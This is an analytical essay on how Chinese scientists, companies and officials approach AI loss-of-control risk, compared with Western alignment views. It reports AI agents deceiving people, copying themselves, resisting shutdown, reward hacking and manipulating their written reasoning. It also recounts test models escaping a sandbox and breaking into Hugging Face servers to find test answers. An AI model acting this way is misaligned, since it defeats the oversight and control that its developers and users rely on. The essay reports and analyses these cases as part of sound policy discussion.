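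Until recently, young researchers had little reason to work on AI safety. In Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024), Fu Jie, who was working on interpretability in Hong Kong, said he spent less than 30 percent of his time on safety, partly because he couldn't get enough funding. He added that the work didn't guarantee career rewards. Conditions have since improved. In July 2026, Labenz attended the opening of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua's College of AI, where speakers named centers in Berkeley and London as their models.

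China still lacks the kind of independent non-profits where much American safety research began. Its safety researchers are mostly professors, so they can pursue unpopular ideas only if their universities tolerate it. Labenz asked one professor who had published widely on safety whether colleagues compared notes over lunch on how likely they thought a catastrophe was. The professor said no and asked whether Americans really did that.

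Zeng's approach to alignment seems unusual even among these researchers. Labenz found that Chinese safety researchers generally want clear rules and reliable compliance, and don't try to give a machine a good character. He asked repeatedly whether anyone was basing alignment on Chinese philosophy and found nobody. One professor explained that they were all engineers and had never studied it. Labenz evidently missed Zeng's group, which draws on Wang Yangming, but he was looking for this kind of work and would probably have noticed a large movement.

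### What companies reveal

The statement in a 2026 DeepSeek paper that "agent execution is untrustworthy" is about agents that damage files, exhaust resources or disturb other programs, not about superintelligence. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the isolated computing environments, or sandboxes, in which DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. The statement is the sixth of seven conditions that the designers had to allow for, which also include agents starting in sudden bursts and occupying memory while they wait. Liang Wenfeng, who co-signed the paper, is the last of more than 100 authors.

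The paper does show that DeepSeek treats containment as a practical problem. The company's engineers separate the trusted servers that run the training from the sandboxes where agents act, and allow only one path between them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's report on one of its models, explains that engineers frequently see agents try to earn rewards by cheating or accidentally crash their environment during training. The engineers therefore restrict what each sandbox can reach and count a crash as a failed attempt.

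Scale makes this harder. A single unit of the system serves about 3 million sandboxes a day, so if one in 100,000 agents found a way around its limits, it would happen about 30 times a day. Engineers can distrust agents and still find it convenient to let them manage things, and DeepSeek is giving agents some authority over the system itself. Authorized agents can create projects and grant permissions using the same controls as people, but only within the limits set for them.

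In September and October 2026, Concordia AI reported safety measures at other companies: ByteDance had a new safety department, Z.ai was releasing a new GLM model in stages, and Kimi's developer was curbing the model's use for cyberattacks. These are sensible measures against misuse and accidents, but a company could take them even if its leaders had never thought about superintelligence.

Labenz reports that five of ten companies publish safety evaluations. His best guess is that Chinese companies haven't published their own risk frameworks because both they and the government see setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published one would be overstepping. If he is right, a company's silence is only weak evidence that its leaders don't care, though the arrangement also suits companies that don't want to make promises.

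### Is the debate real?

Chinese writings and experiments from the past ten years are enough to refute the assumption, held by some Americans, that there is little debate in China about the risks of AI. Thomas Mahnken, a defense analyst, told a congressional hearing in 2025 that he suspected "there is no parallel conversation going on in the PRC about all the risks". Karson Elmgren, who quotes him in Logogram, calls the general assumption silly and attributes it to people who don't read Chinese.

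Elmgren says that most of the sources he cites are in Chinese and appeared on Chinese platforms. Many are speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them in English. They would be a very ineffective way to deceive foreigners, which counts against a possible objection that the Chinese stage the debate to make Beijing look responsible while its laboratories race ahead.

His answer is convincing for the three men he studied, Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo. But he chose them partly because Western media had paid them less attention, and such people have probably spoken mostly to Chinese audiences. Zeng, Xue Lan and Fu Ying have all addressed foreign audiences, so the better evidence for them is that they say similar things in Chinese and English. Zeng's case for slowing down appeared in Chinese first, and the Ditchley statement is firmer in Chinese than in English.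 The opening of the Tsinghua hub is also useful evidence, because Labenz found no English-language coverage of it.

Experts can be insincere even when speaking to a Chinese audience. Elmgren thinks it plausible that some talk about safety largely to join a global class of farsighted visionaries, and he suspects this most where their interest is recent and shallow. By that test, the evidence on Huang is mixed. He was already writing about a superbrain in 2015, but BAAI has done little safety research. Zhou came to the subject later, but his laboratory has done a great deal of it.

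The risk scientists take in making a public statement is a better guide to their concern than how alarming the statement sounds. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, a position their own government had not adopted. Almost anyone can say, without risk, that AI should be safe and beneficial.

Even an insincere warning can affect how the public sees AI. Elmgren points out that these scientists are among the most authoritative voices that Chinese people with a moderate interest in AI will hear on what it may do to society. Listeners who come to believe AI could escape control will judge later accidents with that in mind.

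### What the limits on speech do to the record

Prominent people in China generally avoid contradicting the Communist Party's guidelines in public, and some repeat a message because officials have told them to. Elmgren thinks that experts have considerable freedom on topics where the leadership has not yet settled on a view, and that what they choose to say about those topics reveals something about their beliefs.

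The same statement can be stronger or weaker evidence of a scientist's own views depending on when it was made. In 2015 or 2021, a scientist who warned of uncontrollable AGI was not repeating an official slogan. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for better safeguards against loss of control, and since then such a warning has been safer to make and is weaker evidence of what the speaker believes. Gao Wen may be entirely sincere when he says that development is paramount, but his words are also close to a long-standing party phrase, so they call for the same caution.

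The limits affect some subjects much more than others. The New York Times reports that censors removed posts about crashes involving autonomous driving, and that state media compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement. China doesn't permit independent labor unions, which have been among the loudest critics of AI in the West. Superintelligence is a comparatively safe topic, since people can warn about a future machine without accusing any official of a mistake. Public statements from China may therefore make people seem more concerned with distant dangers, relative to present ones, than they are.

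It is possible to criticize Chinese companies by name. Concordia AI publishes its risk indices in Chinese and English, apparently without difficulty. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), a Chinese safety group announced in October 2026 that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down. The group also found that the model could exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

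Researchers in China also publish such findings about Chinese models. Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested their limits (*China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, carried by AsiaOne, 2026). In one, agents trying to win a simulated business tender lied about their abilities, and kept lying when told to try again. Some of the researchers were from a laboratory of Zhou Hongyi's company, 360.

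Most of these were controlled experiments, and Reuters found no evidence that an agent running on a Chinese model had escaped to the wider internet on its own. Outsiders can see much less of what happens inside companies. Reuters notes that Chinese AI companies haven't faced the same scrutiny as American ones, or the same calls from whistleblowers and executives for a slowdown. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face might go unreported in China.

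Where incidents are rarely disclosed, a lack of reports is weak evidence that none occurred. Suppose that in each of two countries there is a 50 percent chance that an AI agent has escaped from a laboratory. In the first, an escape would become public 80 percent of the time, so the absence of a report lowers the chance to about 17 percent. In the second, an escape would become public only 20 percent of the time, so the absence of a report lowers it only to about 44 percent. This makes it hard to check Eric Xu's suggestion that Chinese developers may not yet have encountered the dangers Americans describe.

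### Western warnings with China left out

Chinese readers also get their ideas about superintelligence from abroad. Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, collected 61 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four American works: Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", the scenario "AI 2027", "Superintelligence Strategy" by Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors, and Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026). Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, estimates that the coverage of "AI 2027" and of Amodei's essay probably drew more than a million readers each.

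He describes the coverage as serious and sympathetic. His figures support "serious" better than "sympathetic", because 85 percent of the pieces took no position on what they summarized. A million readers is a small part of China's population, though it may include a large part of its AI industry. Labenz heard of one big Chinese technology company that has an AI agent read the American safety debate every day and write a report on it.

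All four works discuss competition between the United States and China at length, but only 43 percent of the Chinese pieces about them mentioned it. The share was 60 percent for "AI 2027" and 18 percent for Amodei's essay. Some omissions may be innocent, since a short summary has to leave things out, but others clearly are not. A financial news site published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay without the paragraph that singles out the Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation replaced the party's name with "large state entities".

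Duff thinks that editors made these cuts without an order from the state. The originals were freely accessible in mainland China, and some pieces did discuss what the originals said about China. He adds that readers may care more about technology than about geopolitics. The editors could still have been censoring themselves, since an editor who is unsure where the limits are has good reason to cut a paragraph that most readers won't miss.

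The cuts probably helped the argument about loss of control spread, because it reached Chinese readers as a warning about machines rather than an accusation against their government. They also gave those readers a misleading idea of the people making the argument. In January an influential WeChat account called Amodei "gentle and elegant". Readers who saw only the trimmed essay would have been surprised by the demand for chip controls that Beijing attacked in September.

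## How far has the Chinese state taken up the scientists' warnings?

The Chinese state has adopted much of what the scientists say about the danger, but few of the measures they want. Since 2024 regulators have described how AI might escape human control, and in July 2026 Xi Jinping called for better safeguards against it. The main official texts contain no call to slow AI development.

It is harder to tell whether the scientists caused this. Their influence is documented where they helped write a text or sat on the body that issued it. Where an official repeats an idea that a scientist expressed earlier, influence is only plausible, because the official may have got the idea from someone else.

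### The first steps

The earliest and clearest case of the state taking up the scientists' warnings is a set of ethical norms issued in 2021, which say that AI must always remain under human control. Xue Lan chaired the committee that issued the norms and Zeng Yi was a member, so both were involved in making that rule. Singer and colleagues consider the norms the first significant sign of concern about catastrophic risks in Chinese policy. The binding rules of the next two years dealt with other issues, such as recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and politically sensitive content.

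In July 2023 Zeng and China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, both spoke at the Security Council's briefing on AI. Zhang wanted to keep AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse" and to ensure that people could "press the stop button at critical moments", as quoted by MIRI. He had presumably prepared his speech before he heard Zeng's, so their speeches are better evidence that the two shared a concern than that Zeng influenced him.

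A year later the party's Central Committee set the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". It listed this with other matters of public safety, including pandemics and cybersecurity, but didn't specify which risks it meant. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior official from Jiangsu province then went further in People's Daily, calling for research on the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models".

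The scientists were trying to be heard that summer. Andrew Yao told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue was the lead drafter of a paper that described AI safety as a global public good. Xi had praised Yao's scientific work in a public letter, which shows that Yao has the leadership's respect, but not that anyone there took his advice on AI. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that the scientists influenced the Central Committee's decision.

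### CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the scientists' most visible success. The idea came from people who had watched Britain and the United States announce AI safety institutes in November 2023. At BAAI's conference in June 2024, several Chinese panelists were enthusiastic when Max Tegmark raised the possibility of a Chinese institute. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations mentioning a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", but no official announcement came for months.

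CnAISDA appeared in February 2025, at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. Fu Ying wrote about it in the South China Morning Post on 12 February, although MIRI dates its founding to June 2025.

It is a network of existing bodies, so the government did not have to pick one over the others. The members include Tsinghua University, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The most surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, a body under the industry ministry with little record in AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to provide support services or to represent development interests.

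Three people from Tsinghua gave the network much of its standing:

- **Fu Ying** presented it to the world. She announced it in Paris as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes and said that it had government support, although its website doesn't list her.
- **Andrew Yao** brought scientific prestige and his Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which co-hosted the launch.
- **Xue Lan** brought experience of advising the State Council. His institute at Tsinghua was the other host.

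The scientists' influence is well documented, at least on the network's stated aims. The initiative presented at the launch calls for a scientific consensus on "red lines" and for early-warning thresholds for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". Five months earlier, Fu, Yao, Xue and Zeng had all signed the Venice statement, which called for such thresholds. The initiative's Chinese version calls for early warning (预警) about dangerous systems but doesn't mention thresholds, so it doesn't commit anyone to deciding in advance how much capability is too much.

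CnAISDA can speak for Chinese institutions abroad, exchange methods with foreign institutes and advise the government. When Singer and colleagues studied it in mid-2025, it didn't test models itself and had no visible staff or budget of its own. Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. Several of CnAISDA's members test models, but they already did so before joining. Nothing suggests the network can order a company to hand over a model or delay a release.

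CnAISDA's website was only in English, which suggests that its main audience was foreign. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. If they are right, the scientists got their institution by offering the state a way into those discussions.

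### Three versions of the safety framework

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has overseen an AI Safety Governance Framework since September 2024. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the framework's first two versions.

| Version | What the drafters wrote about loss of control |
|---|---|
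| September 2024 | Future AI might obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control |
| September 2025 | AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power |
| September 2026 | AI development might show a self-accelerating trend that exceeds human control |

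In 2024 the drafters wrote only that such a future could not be ruled out, a cautious claim that few scientists on either side of the debate would reject. But neither they nor their regulator had explicitly set out a scenario of this kind before. Copying and power seeking were also two of the five red lines that scientists had agreed on in Beijing six months earlier. The drafters may well have read the scientists' statement, and it plausibly influenced them, but the overlap doesn't prove this because Western writers had described the same dangers years earlier.

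The "leap" in the 2025 version makes the problem harder for regulators, because a system could go from harmless to uncontrollable between two inspections. If AI improved gradually, officials could watch it approach a dangerous level and tighten the rules in time. The drafters also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary that the regulator published on its website later explained that this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development, though the commentary doesn't have the standing of the framework.

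The word "leap" describes only how fast a system improves. "Self-acceleration", the term in the September 2026 version, also suggests that the cause is recursive self-improvement, which Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and their co-authors had warned about in 2021. But by 2026 American laboratories were openly discussing AI that does AI research, so the drafters could have found the idea in many other places.

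Zhou Bowen had a more direct channel through his working group at TC260, the standards body that issued the 2024 framework. The group was formed only in March 2026, too late to affect the framework's first two versions, but he could have had a say in the third. Yang Qingfeng lists a specialist from the state electronics standards institute among the expert advisers to his July 2026 Fudan University report on the risks of superintelligence.

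The framework is guidance and carries no penalties. The joint guidelines on AI agents that the regulator issued in May 2026 are more practical. Developers must improve their ability to detect an agent's improper behavior, intervene, block it and recover. Users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning and software flaws, so the term seems to refer to malfunctions that a company can repair. Even so, a developer that can reliably block a misbehaving agent will be better prepared for a more dangerous one.

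### Xi Jinping's speech of July 2026

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He warned that AI was advancing "at a staggering speed" and said that people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in the translation MIRI quotes. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI always stays under human control. He also wanted countries to build a global governance framework by consensus.

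Most of this had appeared in official texts before. The demand for constant human control was in the 2021 norms. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, and the published summary mentioned "unprecedented risks and challenges" and systems for "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Xi's speechwriters could therefore have drawn the passage on control from earlier texts, without consulting any scientists in 2026.

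That history supports an indirect influence. Xue's committee wrote a phrase into a minor document, and five years later the country's leader used nearly the same words. But "under human control" is an obvious thing to say about a machine, and nobody has published an account of how the speech came about. According to 观察者网, Zeng had told the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI. His remarks probably came too late to change Xi's speech, and the idea was by then no longer new in official circles. Singer and colleagues wrote in 2025, about an earlier speech by Xi, that CnAISDA's group "may be" influencing the leadership, and the evidence still doesn't support a much stronger claim.

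The state also influences how scientists present their warnings. In the dialogue that People's Daily published in January, Zeng praised China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and its emphasis on coordinating development and security. A scientist who writes for the party's newspaper has good reason to present a warning as an application of existing policy. Officials can accept such a warning more easily, but they can also more easily do so without changing anything.

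Xi compared AI to a 千里马, a legendary horse that can run a thousand *li* in a day, and said it should run both fast and steadily. Two days later, a commentator on the website of the party journal *Qiushi* explained that AI development would stagnate without speed and be reckless without stability. The dangers the commentator listed were biased algorithms, information bubbles, misuse of data and a wider gap between rich and poor countries, but not machines that escape human control. The commentary's only numerical targets are for foreign aid: 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

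### *Qiushi* on the Hugging Face break-in

The journal's website returned to loss of control on 24 July, when it published a commentary on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test models. Zhong Yan began the commentary, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), roughly "Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?", by saying that what people had long feared had finally happened.

Zhong compared the models to a student who climbs out of the examination hall and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. OpenAI had relaxed the models' safety restrictions to see how much they could do, but still blocked their direct access to the internet. The models found a flaw that let them reach it, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and worked out a way into its servers.

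Zhong explains the break-in with the argument from goals, including Bostrom's paper clip example. Zhong also points out that checking that every sentence an AI produces is safe doesn't make the whole task safe, because an agent can combine hundreds or thousands of small steps into a plan its designers never imagined. A filter for forbidden answers would have done little to stop the break-in, because the danger lay in the sequence of actions.

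Zhong cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI escapes control completely, and Yann LeCun's view that such fears project human behavior onto machines. Zhong sided with those who consider the risk real, but wrote that the answer is to speed up governance while developing AI, and by no means to refuse to develop or use it.

The commentary also blames American policy, which Zhong says leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety. OpenAI does bear responsibility for its test, but blaming American policy is too convenient, because the Chinese model Kimi K3 also got around the restrictions of its test environment. A country's general approach to regulation doesn't stop a capable model from finding a gap in those restrictions.

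Others in China drew a commercial lesson from the incident. Hugging Face said it had used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, to analyze the break-in because more restricted American models were less useful. Chinese developers argue that defenders need models they can inspect and modify. This is a good argument for giving defenders capable tools, but attackers can modify the same models.

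### The article on an "intelligence explosion"

The strongest warning came in a *Qiushi* article in mid-November 2026, a few days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. The article said that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

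An intelligence explosion usually means runaway recursive self-improvement. The more common Chinese term for this is 智能爆炸, which uses the word for a literal explosion. The article uses 智能爆发, which some Chinese readers understand more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence. The looser reading would make the article less specific about how the danger arises, but the warning about survival would remain.

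*Qiushi* is the theoretical journal of the party's Central Committee, but its articles vary in authority. Its editors print Xi's speeches, essays by officials and scholars, and commentaries under pen names. One of these commentaries, by "Wen Ping", appeared two days before Xi's Shanghai speech under a title that means "Let technology always remain a tool of people". Only a text by the leadership states the leadership's position directly. The November article is most safely read as a view the editors were willing to print, which makes it respectable within the party but not a decision of the Central Committee.

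In June, *红旗文稿*, a sister journal of the party's *Qiushi*, had published a rather different opinion. Yang Jianlei described panic about machines replacing people as a misconception that could lead to strategic misjudgments, and argued that AI is a tool with no consciousness or values of its own. The two articles show that editors close to the leadership were still allowing different views within the same year.

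The Chinese scientists' influence is hardest to establish in this article. Its argument resembles that of the 2021 engineering paper and what Zeng has said for years. But seven weeks earlier, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic had warned that automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). An editor in Beijing could have taken the idea from that warning or from the safety framework.

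### A change of mind or the same drive for development?

The case for a real shift is that these texts changed over time. In 2019 a government committee avoided the word "superintelligence". By 2026 a framework from regulators had described how AI could escape human control, Xi himself had mentioned loss of control, and the party's main journal, *Qiushi*, had printed a warning about human survival. All this is hard to explain as a performance for foreigners, because *Qiushi* is written mainly for party members and the framework for Chinese developers.

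Chinese leaders also have their own reasons to worry. Singer and colleagues point out that foreign AI services are largely blocked in China, so a failure in a Chinese model would cause the leadership more trouble than one in an American model. The government also places great value on control over society, so it has little to gain from AI that it can't control.

There is also a case that the state has not taken up the warnings. None of the texts calls for a laboratory to slow down or sets a level of capability at which development must stop. Officials also use the word 安全 ("safety" or "security") when discussing dangers that matter more to them from day to day. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six major risks from AI, the first of which was a direct threat to "our political security, institutional security, and ideological security" (Martin, 2026, *China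 spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) concluded that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable.

Chinese companies talk openly about self-improving AI, as if the state had not turned against it. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", as jacquesthibs reports. The framework and *Qiushi* describe a very similar process as a danger.

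Most likely, officials have come to take the danger more seriously without becoming less eager for AI. They can hold both attitudes if they believe that monitoring and emergency plans will be enough. Zeng doesn't believe this, and neither do the scientists who signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. An emergency plan works only while someone can still stop the system, and a self-accelerating system might leave very little time to do so.

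Zhipu's plan would be a good test of whether regulators take their own warning literally. If they did, they would want to examine a model that trains itself before the company started the training, and they would need the power to refuse permission. A rule to that effect would be much stronger evidence of a shift than another article. Sun Xiaobo, China's senior foreign ministry official for AI, said in August that the country was speeding up research on a broader AI law, which could include such a rule.

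### What Xi and Trump agreed

Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump opposed global rules that could restrain AI, while Xi urged both countries to deal with its security risks and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Trump said he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails".

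The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the only detail. He told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made by "SI", and that SI shouldn't act autonomously in major military operations. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, explains that the Trump administration uses "SI", short for superintelligence, to mean advanced AI in general. The understanding therefore applies to systems that armies could use now, not only to machines more intelligent than people.

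The understanding between Trump and Xi is wider but vaguer than Xi's November 2024 agreement with Joe Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. China's record of the meeting is also short. The word "involved" could mean very little. For example, an officer approving 100 targets an hour would have 36 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to question the machine's choice.

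The understanding fits the scientists' demand that people keep control, which Xi had also made in July. But it covers only military decisions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a company's test, so a repeat of that incident after the summit would not have violated the understanding.

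## How do these positions differ from Western alignment concerns?

Chinese and Western scientists have signed several of the same warnings. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two Turing Award winners who live in Canada, supported the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, as did Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Contrasting Western fear with Chinese harmony is therefore too simple.

"Western" is a loose label. In Logogram, Karson Elmgren uses it for a community whose members often move between San Francisco, Toronto and London. He doubts that it means much to ask whether a researcher of Chinese origin in San Francisco belongs to that community. Dawn Song, who studied at Tsinghua and works in California, co-wrote one of the main Western papers of 2026.

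The Western texts also disagree with one another. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is trying to build very capable systems, but he says in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no laboratory can responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto et al., 2026) concerns AI that takes over AI research. Its 22 authors include Song, Hinton, Bengio and Pachocki. In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limits on superintelligence in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*.

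### Misdirected goals or a self

MIRI argues that a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that building such a machine would be lethally dangerous. This argument doesn't rely on the machine being conscious. Zhang Bo, by contrast, has warned of "subjective consciousness", and Zhao Tingyang argued in 2019 that the danger is AI's self-consciousness, not its capacity.

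But Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen's 2021 warning about self-improvement applies even if the machine isn't conscious, and it needn't be hostile for Zeng Yi's ant analogy to hold. Some Western scientists, meanwhile, describe machines with something like a self. Hinton expects any smart agent to develop two subgoals, "to stay alive" and "to get more control", according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the Chinese business site TMTPost. In October 2026 a repost on the Chinese site Sina quoted Hinton as saying that humanity would be finished once a superintelligence cared more about itself than about protecting people. If Elmgren reads Zhang correctly, Zhang and Hinton fear nearly the same kind of machine.

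Zhao Tingyang and MIRI disagree about which systems are dangerous, not just about terminology. If a system ran a power grid and relentlessly pursued a single target, but couldn't reflect on whether the target was good, Zhao would presumably class it with the chess program he considers harmless. MIRI would worry about the system if it was capable enough. The break-in at Hugging Face counts against Zhao's view, because the agents did it without rewriting their own basic rules.

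Pachocki explains the break-in as a failure to generalize. The agents didn't try to trick people into helping them, but they ignored other boundaries that fell under the same values. He thinks both of the usual training methods have a weakness. Developers can reward good conduct while a model works on tasks, but that conduct may not carry over to situations the training didn't cover. They can also build on the decent behavior a model has picked up from human text, but hard training towards difficult goals can teach it to distort decent-sounding thoughts to fit the goal. His account is compatible with both Ma Xingjun's emphasis on rewards and Zeng's on bad examples.

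### Lasting control or coexistence

Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman don't think alignment alone would be enough, because even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

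Zeng's 2025 plan also gives people the final decision, but he and his co-authors expect people and superintelligence to write their values together later on. Without a permanent limit, OpenAI's proposal could have a similar result. If the limits keep loosening, people will eventually live with machines they can't understand and will need those machines to treat them well.

OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. But language models have been better than people at predicting text for years, so perplexity alone can't show how far a model is ahead of people in science or persuasion. OpenAI would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. In September, Pachocki wrote that one of OpenAI's main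 monitoring methods, reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, was becoming less reliable. Models are getting better at manipulating that reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. If he is right, the first threshold may be close.

Pachocki's aim is similar to Zeng's. He distinguishes goal alignment, in which an AI tries to do the task it was given, from value alignment, in which it keeps to good principles even in unfamiliar situations or when it thinks no one is watching. He wants an aligned AI to have "love for humanity". Zeng made nearly the same distinction in January 2026 when he asked for AI that has morality rather than merely complying with ethical rules. But Zeng thinks morality requires the AI to have a self, which Pachocki doesn't ask for.

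### Hinton's mother and Bengio's scientist

Hinton has gone further than OpenAI in giving up on control. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* that Hinton told a conference in August 2025 that people should be like babies with an AI mother rather than try to dominate AI. According to Fortune, he expects the assumption that humans can control AI to stop holding once AI becomes superintelligent. A baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

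Hinton's proposal closely resembles the Chinese case for empathy, and Zeng's group also traces morality back to the care of offspring. But Zeng would make people fellow citizens, with duties towards AI and a right to make their own choices, while Hinton would put them in the position of a baby, who owes its mother nothing and has no say in how she runs the house. Hinton's version is less demanding because it doesn't depend on people becoming better, but a superintelligence with maternal feelings might overrule them for their own good and never expect them to grow up. Hinton has also offered more of an aim than a method, whereas Zeng's group has at least built small agents that rescue one another.

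Bengio, quoted by The Decoder, wants AI systems to be "fundamentally incapable of harming people". In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without having goals of its own. It would look for theories that could explain the evidence, and it would answer questions with probabilities. For example, it might estimate an 8 percent chance that a new drug would damage the liver, but it would have no goal concerning whether anyone took the drug.

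Such a system could also guard an ordinary agent. The Scientist AI would estimate the chance that each action the agent proposed would cause harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was above a limit that people had set. The limit would have to be strict. With a limit of one in 10,000, an agent that took a million actions a year could still cause up to about 100 harms, even if every estimate was accurate.

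A machine without goals has no reason to keep itself running or to seek power, so Bengio's proposal would address Zhao Tingyang's fear as well as Hinton's. It also fits Zhang Bo's wish to avoid giving machines a self. Zhang's claim that intelligence requires freedom could be raised as an objection, but Bengio could reply that a system can make excellent predictions without being free to act. The harder problem is that somebody could turn Bengio's system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would earn the most money and carrying out the answer. Companies would be tempted to do this because agents save them more work than systems that only give advice.

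On this question, then, Hinton is closer to Zeng than to Bengio, and Bengio is closer to Zhang and Zhao.

### Whose values count

Pachocki defines alignment by "human standards" but doesn't say how to choose among the standards of different people. He is more specific about power, and fears a world in which a few people with a large computer can do what once took thousands of experts. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) also considers a future in which a small group holds power. Chan and colleagues add that a decisive lead in AI could erode the checks and balances within states and companies. A scientist in China would find it hard to say this about the country's own government, although Zeng's red line against targeting masses of people comes close.

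Zeng and his co-authors include other species and AI itself among those whose interests count, and they expect human values to change. Pachocki's essay has nothing comparable. The idea also appears in the West, where philosophers have long debated what people owe to animals and possible machine minds, and Anthropic has a research program on the welfare of its models. Not all Chinese scientists share Zeng's view. Logogram reports that Zhang Bo wants standards that serve all humanity's interests and allow for different ethical views, which is much closer to Pachocki's position.

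Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. They argue that humanity should control its future, but they also count stronger American national security among AI's benefits. A Chinese reader might reasonably ask whether all of humanity would have an equal say.

### When superintelligence is expected

MIRI's researchers can't rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Huang has consistently expected AGI around 2045. In 2024 he forecast that in 20 years machines would be able to do anything humans can, orders of magnitude faster.

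MIRI and Huang agree more about how capable machines can become than about when it will happen. MIRI argues that AI is not limited to the human level because transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, engineers can easily add computing power, and AI can redesign itself. In 2015, Huang gave much the same reasons for thinking that a superbrain was possible, and he looked forward to it.

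People at the leading Western companies tend to expect rapid change. Pachocki thinks AI will increasingly drive its own development in the next few years. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, said that people are "standing in the foothills of the singularity" (Axios, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, 2026). Paul Christiano, an American safety researcher who long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and safely, now sees a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

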